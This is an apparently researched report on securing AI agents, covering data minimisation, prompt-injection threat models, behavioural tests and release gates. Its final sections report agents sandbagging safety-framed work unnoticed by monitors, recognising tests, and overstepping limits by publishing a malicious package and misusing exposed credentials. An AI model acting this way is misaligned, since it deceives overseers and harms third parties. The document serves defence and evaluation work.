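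This is a reference monitor whose policy includes the purpose of each call. The sample code has two gaps that a real version would have to fix. It accepts the purpose as a label supplied with the call, so something other than the agent must set that label. It also checks the names of fields but not their contents. If the policy allowed a "special requests" field, the assistant could describe Elena's operation there. Navaie advises developers to restrict outputs to fixed types, which works for dates and room categories but does little for free text.

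The safeguards become stricter as the stakes rise. Suggesting an itinerary needs only read access and temporary memory. Booking requires the outgoing check, and handling refunds also requires a person's review. Navaie acknowledges that the checks add delay and sometimes block legitimate calls, and recommends first running them in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. The piece contains no measurements, so it is unknown how much delay the checks add or how often they block legitimate calls.

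### Giving the working agent less to leak

A better design often reduces the data before any check is needed. In an example from the AEPD, an agent needs to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The same reasoning applies to each step of a task. The step that corrects an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

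Zhang and colleagues built this idea into AgentSandbox, which separates the agent that knows the user from the agent that deals with outsiders. Elena's trip would go through it as follows:

1. A lasting agent, which holds her profile and preferences, receives the request. It never contacts outside services.
2. A data minimiser selects what the task needs, such as the city, the dates and the wish for a lift. It withholds her identity number and her correspondence.
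3. A temporary agent, created for this trip, receives only that selection and searches for flights and hotels. If it needs more, it has to go back to the minimiser, which can refuse or ask Elena to justify the disclosure.
4. A firewall with fixed rules checks the traffic in both directions. It converts replies from outside into a set format, which should exclude a hidden order to pay somebody 500 dollars. It also inspects outgoing messages for data that the policy does not allow.
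5. A response filter cleans the temporary agent's results before the lasting agent reads them. The system then discards the temporary agent, along with any hostile instructions it picked up.

A hotel cannot trick the temporary agent into revealing Elena's identity number, because the agent never had it. Withholding the number is more reliable than using a filter that has to recognise it in the agent's output.

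On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox cut the average attack success rate from 44.35% to 4.34%. The paper's text gives the undefended agent's attack success rate as 58.84%, but its results table shows that this is the share of tasks completed under attack. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 82.00% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 83.81%. Under attack, the protected agent completed about 65%, compared with 59% for the undefended agent, although it did worse on banking tasks.

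These results are weak evidence about privacy, because the test counts only how often an attacker takes over the agent. An agent that told every hotel about Elena's operation would still pass. The test also used one fixed attack and no adaptive ones. The minimiser's policy is a language model prompt that the system keeps rewriting to balance privacy against finished tasks. If that balance favours finishing tasks too much, the minimiser will learn to overshare.

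### Enforcement in the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the decision further from the agent. All of an agent's traffic would pass through a "sidecar", a separate program that allows, redacts or refuses each request, or asks the user. The sidecar would follow rules written by a central system that the agent cannot reach. Each agent would start with no connections and, for each task, receive a permission naming the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

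Their justification comes from a classic argument in network design that a function belongs at the endpoints of a network if only the endpoints can carry it out completely. For preventing leaks, the endpoint is the agent, and a manipulated agent cannot reliably stop its own leaks.

The sidecar applies contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information should fit the norms of its setting, by checking the sender, the recipient, the task and labels attached to the data. It would stop an agent from sending a restaurant medical details that are appropriate for a health service. Somebody still has to write these norms. In Tran and colleagues' design, fixed rules handle only the clear cases, and requests that depend on context go to a second component that can use language models. That is better than letting the agent check its own disclosures, but a model may again make the hardest decisions.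 The design has not yet been tested.

Both the sidecar and Navaie's check require each piece of data to be classified. A company's customer database has labelled columns, but its emails and meeting notes do not. The AEPD recommends cataloguing such material with automated tools before agents use it, but those tools will sometimes miss things.

### The case that consent has failed

Even perfect control over outgoing data does not settle who agreed to the disclosure. Jenkins and colleagues observe that current practice treats consent as a single event in which one person permits one service to do something for one purpose. In their example, an agent shares a user's address with a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant that the user might have preferred. The user cannot take the address back. If a user withdraws consent halfway through a task, other agents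 may keep working as if they still had it.

An agent can also process data about people who have not consented. Elena's colleague, for example, never agreed to let an agent read about the divorce. An agent can also infer things that nobody disclosed. A user who often asks it to read messages aloud may have poor eyesight, and an assistant that schedules pet-care deliveries can work out when a home is empty. Laws that protect fixed categories of sensitive data may not cover such clues.

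Asking for consent at every step would probably fail because people would click through the requests, which is how cookie banners failed. Many users of coding agents already click through permission prompts.

One reply is that much of this processing never depended on consent, since an employer booking business travel can usually rely on another legal basis. Consent matters more for consumer assistants and for health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The ICO partly agrees with the workshop about these cases. It expects explicit consent to be difficult unless people have a real choice, for example because the service also works without their health data. It adds that agents' complex data flows make it harder to remove information when somebody withdraws consent.

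A second response is to make consent more precise. The AEPD suggests letting people choose by type of data, use and recipient, list what they always or never allow, and change their minds at any time. An agent should not give consent on its user's behalf without some control. If it contacts outside services with one-time tokens instead of the user's identity, any consent it gives has little effect.

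In the workshop's restaurant case, a simpler remedy is that the agent could ask about free tables without giving an address and disclose it, if at all, only once a booking is certain. Data minimisation can therefore provide some of the protection that consent provides poorly. It does not help when the first provider demands the data before it will answer, or when agents pass data among themselves in ways nobody designed.

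The workshop's disagreement about contextual integrity rests on a similar distinction. A sidecar could enforce people's clear expectations about what a hotel should know, but there are no settled customs to enforce when agents negotiate with other agents for several people at once. Jenkins and colleagues suggest developing group consent for some of those cases, and keeping sensitive data on the user's device so that fewer disclosures need anyone's agreement.

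### Records that become surveillance

Elena could discover the misuse of her note only if somebody kept a record of it. Navaie proposes recording each step an agent takes, including the tool, the fields sent, the purpose, the legal basis, the country and the outcome. This record would show Elena which hotels received her name, but it would also give her employer a detailed account of her movements and working habits. The Valencia workshop calls this the traceability paradox. It is worst in high-stakes uses such as medicine, where an agent's errors need investigation but the record of its work may contain patients' most intimate information.

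The AEPD warns that logs about an agent's users can turn into "hyper-surveillance". It is particularly concerned about language models that serve several departments, because their logs combine prompts about hiring, health and travel that the company would otherwise keep apart. It proposes that shared components record only the origin and type of each request, and that each department keep its own log of the contents, with pseudonyms and expiry dates.

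Jenkins and colleagues propose similar measures, including separate layers of records and longer retention for evidence of incidents than for routine activity. Navaie's trace could also name the fields sent without copying their contents. That would be enough to show that a hotel received Elena's dates, but an investigator would need the text itself to establish whether hidden text in an email caused a payment. Navaie's checklist calls for logging every step, but the section on costs suggests recording only a sample of low-risk events.

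Hospitals already face this conflict when they log which staff open a patient's file, and they manage it without abandoning privacy or accountability. Agents produce far more records, spread over more companies, so it matters more to limit who can see them and how long they are kept. Jenkins and colleagues accept that how much to keep is a judgement about competing interests. Better engineering can only reduce the trade-off.

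### What measurement can settle

Researchers could already measure how much unnecessary data agents disclose and how far the proposed controls reduce it. They could invent people with full mailboxes and give agents a few hundred ordinary tasks, including some in which the first provider has no availability. Independent reviewers would mark beforehand which facts each task requires. The researchers would then count the other facts that reach each outside service when agents run with no protection, a check like Navaie's, AgentSandbox or a sidecar. They would also test each set-up against attackers who know how it works. Afterwards they would request deletion on behalf of the invented people and search every store, including summaries and rewritten instructions, for what remained. Navaie calls for shared benchmarks of this kind.

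If a control prevented most unnecessary disclosures and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks, the claim that data minimisation cannot survive open-ended tasks would be much weaker. If agents completed far fewer tasks without data that reviewers had judged unnecessary, there would be reason to doubt the reviewers' judgement of what was necessary.

Regulators and courts will have to decide how broadly a company may define an agent's purpose, when the maker of a consumer assistant counts as a controller, and what duties that maker has to people who write to its users. These are legal questions that experiments cannot settle. The British guidance due in spring 2027 may answer some of them in the UK, and the Irish regulator is still examining agents with its European counterparts. If authorities reached clear and consistent answers using the existing definitions, there would be less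 reason to replace those definitions. Repeated disagreement about the same product would support the workshop's view.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to take account of the state of the art, so if a control proves effective at a reasonable cost, regulators could soon expect every company to use it.

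## Can testing before release vouch for an agent?

A check that kept Elena's passport number out of a hotel's records during testing protects her later only if the released agent behaves as it did in testing. Older delivery pipelines could mostly assume this, because the same input normally gave the same result and an approved version did not change. Neither is true of an agent, so engineers have begun to rework the pipeline, from the threat model to the alarms that run after release.

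### Guidance still in progress

In February, Microsoft (2026) extended its Security Development Lifecycle to AI systems. It argues that purpose limits and sensitivity labels are hard to enforce because an AI system mixes documents, commands and tool results in one place, and that new models and tools arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. The extension adds six areas of practice: threat modelling for AI, observability (records of what a running system is doing), memory protection, identity and access rules for agents, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft describes each area in one line and promises detailed guidance later. The announcement shows what an experienced company found missing from its own process, but it is not detailed enough to build a pipeline from.

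NIST is adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from which US agencies choose their safeguards. In NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an "overlay" selects and modifies these controls for one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It aimed to publish the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. An agency that wants to run an agent still has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

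Industry groups have moved faster. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web flaws, published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on 10 November 2026. This guide for builders covers an agent's whole life, including its supply chain and assurance testing. Vendors also sell tools for this work under names such as "AgentSecOps", largely a marketing label with no agreed meaning. According to Endor Labs' *The Secure Agentic Development Lifecycle (ADLC), Explained*, a rival label, the "agentic development lifecycle", can refer either to agents that help a team write software or to agents that the team builds as its product.

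### Threat modelling when every text is a way in

The bookshop's team could list the ways an attacker could get into its photo feature. Every message sent to the email assistant opens a new way in, so its team needs a broader list of risks to help it think about attacks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) provides one. The right-hand column applies each risk to the email assistant.

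| OWASP risk | What it could mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden comment adds a theft to the invoice run |
| Tool misuse | The assistant pays one bill forty times with its ordinary payment tool |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked credential opens the finance director's mailbox |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the accounting connector contains a poisoned description |
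| Unexpected code execution | The assistant runs a script attached to an invoice |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false account enters the stored list of regular suppliers |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges a sub-agent's report that an invoice is genuine |
| Cascading failures | A wrong exchange rate spreads to the agents for accounts and forecasts |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident summary persuades the user to approve a false invoice |
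| Rogue agents | The assistant conceals a payment that went wrong |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten risks, but give no figures on how often each risk occurs. The list is therefore better for finding gaps than for deciding which to close first. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) matches each risk with controls, warning signs and points at which managers should check. Its first control for goal hijacking is to separate the system's instructions from all external data. CaMeL and FIDES solve this problem, but only by leaving some legitimate tasks undone.

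In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a method for finding where such threats enter a system. A team divides its system into seven layers: the model, the data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users, services and other agents. It lists the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers, which it might miss by checking each layer separately. For the email assistant, one such attack could begin in the ecosystem, where a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a change of bank details. The assistant saves the new details in its data. A month later it pays the false account with valid credentials, and the log in the evaluation layer shows a routine payment to a known supplier.

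Dehghantanha suggests turning such a map into a number, the "privilege escalation distance", which is the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. If the assistant can pay as soon as it has read an email, the distance is very short, and a monitor between the model and the bank lengthens it. A team can compare this number between two designs without running either. In its basic form, though, the measure counts every step equally, so an approval prompt that most people click through would add as much distance as a fixed rule that nobody can bypass.

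All these methods describe a system at one moment. When a user connects a calendar to the email assistant, the threat model becomes outdated, so the team has to revise it for every new connector or decide in advance which connectors users may add.

### More than code in the version history

For ordinary software, a team mostly needs to track code, dependencies and settings. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, standing instructions, tool descriptions, policies and memory. Suppose a manager adds "settle overdue invoices promptly" to the email assistant's instructions. The code is the same, so a code scanner won't flag the change, but the assistant may now pay a false reminder that it used to question.

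The team therefore needs to store these files with the code, review changes to them as it would review code changes, and rerun the tests after each change. Dehghantanha wants every test report to include the agent's version, settings and list of tools, along with hashes of its prompts and policies. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. Anyone can then check whether the agent in use is the one that passed.

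Attackers already target these files. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises OWASP's review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026. The review includes two waves of self-spreading malware from May and June, the first of which infected more than 170 software packages. The malware exploited configuration files for coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to run malicious code repeatedly. Microsoft wants companies to protect training data and model weights as carefully as source code. It gives the hypothetical example of a login system whose image model an attacker has trained to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle for any account.

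Version control cannot prevent changes to parts of an agent that somebody else runs. Users can read the code of a tool installed on their own computer and keep a fixed version of it, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. Hashing the tool's description would reveal changes to the description but not to the tool's behavior. Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its own directory, and advises companies to treat any others as untrusted and run them on fake data first. A hostile operator could still change a tool after it passes that trial.

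### Tests of what the agent did

A code scanner can inspect the harness, but no line of code contains the email assistant's decision to pay a particular invoice. Tests therefore have to examine its actions. Gupta (2026) describes a small framework for this in *AgentTrustCI*, published in November. It adds tests to the automatic build of a Java program, and each test works on a trace, meaning a record of the tool calls, their parameters and results, and the final answer. The framework checks a trace in three steps and stops at the first failure:

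1. The policy check asks whether each tool was allowed and whether its parameters followed the rules.
2. The grounding check looks for claims in the final answer that the tool results do not support, such as an invented ticket number.
3. The trajectory check compares the order of the calls with the expected order. It can insist on an exact sequence or allow extra steps in between.

In one of Gupta's cases, a user asks for details of a product. The rules for this request allow only a direct lookup, but the agent searches the catalogue before looking up the product. Its answer is correct and every tool it used is allowed, so the trace passes the first two checks and fails the third. An extra search may be harmless, and Gupta leaves it to the workflow's owner, who writes the expected sequence, to decide whether to allow one.

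The framework classified all 55 test cases correctly, rejecting the 30 traces that contained a fault, including 12 marked critical, and accepting the 25 that did not. Each check alone classified only 35 cases correctly, because Gupta had designed the test set so that each could detect ten faults the other two could not. A full evaluation took 3.4 microseconds on average.

Gupta wrote both the cases and the rules, and used no live model. The results show that the checks work as intended on the faults Gupta had in mind, but Gupta acknowledges that they don't show how many real faults the checks would catch. Even if the 25 acceptable traces had been a random sample of real ones, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 11%.

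If the framework were applied to the email assistant, a policy rule listing the permitted accounts would reject the 900-euro payment prompted by the hidden comment. The grounding check would not detect that the summary left the payment out, because it tests only the claims an answer makes. It also accepts partial text matches, so a report of a 900-euro payment would pass if any tool result contained "1900". The rule against repeated steps counts calls to a tool without comparing their parameters, so it cannot distinguish a duplicate payment from payments to two different suppliers. A team could fix these faults with more detailed checks, but it would have to anticipate each one.

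Somebody also has to keep the expected sequences up to date. Gupta warns against automatically replacing them with whatever the agent did most recently, because the tests would pass after any change in its behaviour, including a harmful one. A person should review each new expectation and the reason for it.

The framework's usefulness therefore depends on fresh traces from the agent a team is about to release. Gupta's software replays stored traces, and the part that would capture new ones is only a proposal. Running the real agent also accounts for most of the cost.

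### Attack suites as release gates

A team can run attacks against each new version of an agent and refuse to release it if too many succeed. Dehghantanha proposes a gate based on the "Unsafe Action Rate", the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. The scenarios include ordinary ones as well as attacks, so the rate also counts mistakes made without an attack. In the example rule, a release should not raise this rate by more than 2 percentage points for any type of attack. Nobody has yet reported how well the rule works in practice.

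The rest of Dehghantanha's advice is about getting a reliable score. The agent should never grade itself. Wherever possible, fixed rules should decide the result from evidence such as changed files or records of network traffic, and people should check 10 to 20% of the automatic labels. The test harness should wipe the agent's memory between runs so that one attack cannot affect the next.

The tests themselves need strong isolation. In July, OpenAI's test agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's live data-processing machines, according to SC Media. In another evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions that called for a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed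 there to get into a security company's systems. Pre-release tests that can cause such incidents need credentials that work nowhere else and their own copies of any outside service.

### How many runs a gate needs

Suppose 300 attacks on the email assistant all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%, but even at a rate of 0.5%, all 300 attacks would fail about 22% of the time.

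Comparing two versions takes more runs, because chance affects both results. Suppose attacks on the current version succeed 2% of the time (*p*₁ = 0.02), and the team wants to notice if the new version's rate is 4% (*p*₂ = 0.04). It accepts a 5% risk of blocking a version that is no worse, and wants an 80% chance of blocking one that has reached 4%. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each version:

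*n* = [1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 0.03. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is about 900 runs per version.

Dehghantanha's example of a balanced test suite has 100 trials for each type of attack, and the 2-point rule performs poorly with so few. The rule also has a flaw that more trials cannot fix, as the table shows for an agent whose current rate is 2%.

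| Runs per version | When the gate blocks a release | Chance of blocking an unchanged agent | Chance of blocking an agent whose rate has doubled to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Measured rise above 2 points | 10% | 41% |
| 900 | Measured rise above 2 points | 0.1% | 47% |
| 900 | Rise too large to be chance (5% test) | 5% | 80% |

When the true rise is 2 points, the measured rise exceeds 2 points at most about half the time, however many runs the team makes. To catch such a rise reliably, the gate has to block at a smaller measured difference, about 1.3 points in this example. Dehghantanha calls for power analyses like the one above, and a team that ran one would discover the problem.

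Testing several types of attack increases the number of false alarms. Dehghantanha's taxonomy has eight types, and with 100 trials of each, the 2-point rule would block an unchanged agent more than half the time. Even the 5% test would block it about a third of the time. The team can rerun only the type that failed, with fresh trials, before deciding.

Running each of eight types of attack 900 times on each of two versions takes 14,400 runs. If each run takes two minutes and 100 run at once, the whole suite takes almost five hours, whereas the bookshop's quick checks took a few minutes. A practical pipeline would run trace checks and a small attack suite after every change, and the full suite only before a release or a change of model.

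The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the attacks resemble the ones the agent will face. Three hundred repetitions of one email measure only the agent's response to that email. Three hundred variations from one attack tool may add little, since such tools tend to reword a trick that works. Once a defence is public, attackers will adapt to it in ways that a fixed test suite does not cover. A team learns more from trying 30 different attack ideas ten times each than from trying one idea 300 times, although the formula no longer applies to the result.

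### Alarms and shutdown after release

An agent that passes its tests can still fail in rare cases, so the team has to monitor it after release too. Dehghantanha suggests tracking the share of actions that fall outside the agent's assigned role. A sudden rise can mean that somebody has hijacked the agent, that its behaviour has drifted or that the role was badly defined.

The measure misses attacks that stay within the role, because the log records them as ordinary authorised calls. To detect them, a monitor needs evidence from outside the log, such as a matching purchase order for each payment or a label showing that the account number came from a stranger's email. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this adds delay and does not catch everything.

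Isolation can make monitoring harder, because the virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also keeps out a company's security software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

Microsoft includes shutdown among its six new areas, and Dehghantanha proposes measuring it with drills. Testers start a harmless but detectable incident, such as a prompt that sends the agent into an endless loop, and time how long the automatic switch or an operator takes to stop it. They report the slowest cases as well as the median. If a hijacked email assistant makes 30 payments an hour of up to 2,000 euros each, a team that needs 20 minutes to stop it could lose 20,000 euros. A team that usually needs two minutes but occasionally needs an hour could lose 60,000. Besides stopping the model, the team has to cancel its credentials, halt any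 sub-agents and scheduled runs, and clear its memory of whatever the attacker planted, or the next session may start with the same instruction.

### Models that notice the test

A capable model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas a conventional program can do so only if somebody writes code for that purpose. The UK AI Security Institute published evidence of this in October 2026. In a July test, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often.

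The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better when they suspect a test, and the scores alone can't show which. In one replay, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This complicates the second explanation, because the attacks probably didn't depend on the model believing nobody would get hurt, unless it disbelieved what it was told.

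Models can also perform below their ability without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found its exact cause.

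This finding is a problem for release gates because teams increasingly use agents to write tests. An agent that puts less effort into safety work could produce a weak attack suite that the next version would easily pass. OpenAI found the gap by giving the model pairs of tasks that differed only in their framing. A team could check its test-writing agent the same way, or plant known flaws in a practice system and count how many the agent's suite finds.

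### A release that tests stopped

Tests can still lead a company to shelve a model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

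A company gains nothing commercially by shelving a finished model, so its decision to shelve this one is good evidence that the tests found something serious. In general, a failure deserves more trust than a pass, because a model that recognises a test might hide bad behaviour but has little reason to invent any. The decision doesn't show how many problems the same tests miss. For example, GPT-6 Astra, whose hidden underperformance OpenAI described in November, had got through testing.

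### Assurance that continues after release

Jenkins and colleagues want assessors to keep auditing agents in use, and AWS would grant agents more autonomy based on continuing evaluation. Both approaches need a clear trigger for retesting. A change to the model, the instructions, a policy or a tool's description can start a new run automatically. Remote tools and stored memories can change without triggering a run, so the team also has to run a sample of tests on a schedule, against the live services and with a copy of the agent's accumulated memory.

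The tests need to look like ordinary work. Teams can build them from recorded sessions, with users' consent and personal details removed, and vary the clues that might show the agent it is being tested. If the agent's behaviour changes with those clues, its scores are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Some of the attacks should come from people outside the company who know how the defences work, and developers should not train the agent on those attacks. A failed test after release has to have consequences, so somebody needs the authority to withdraw the agent or reduce its permissions that day, even if customers depend on it.

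To check whether its tests predict how an agent will perform in use, a team could publish the attack success rate it expects before each release, then send harmless attacks to the live agents of customers who have agreed. For the email assistant, the planted invoices could name an account that belongs to the customer, so that any payment would return to them. With 900 planted messages per release, the team would have a good chance of noticing if the success rate was 2% in testing but 4% in use. It could repeat the exercise one month and six months later to learn how quickly test results go out of date.

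If the live rates stayed close to the predictions over many releases and several companies, buyers could reasonably treat a recent pass as evidence about the agent they are using. A pass would be much weaker evidence if planted attacks succeeded several times more often than predicted, or if most serious incidents followed tool changes that no scheduled test had detected. Developers would then have to rely on limits that hold however the agent behaves, such as a cap on payments, and use release tests mainly to reject bad versions.
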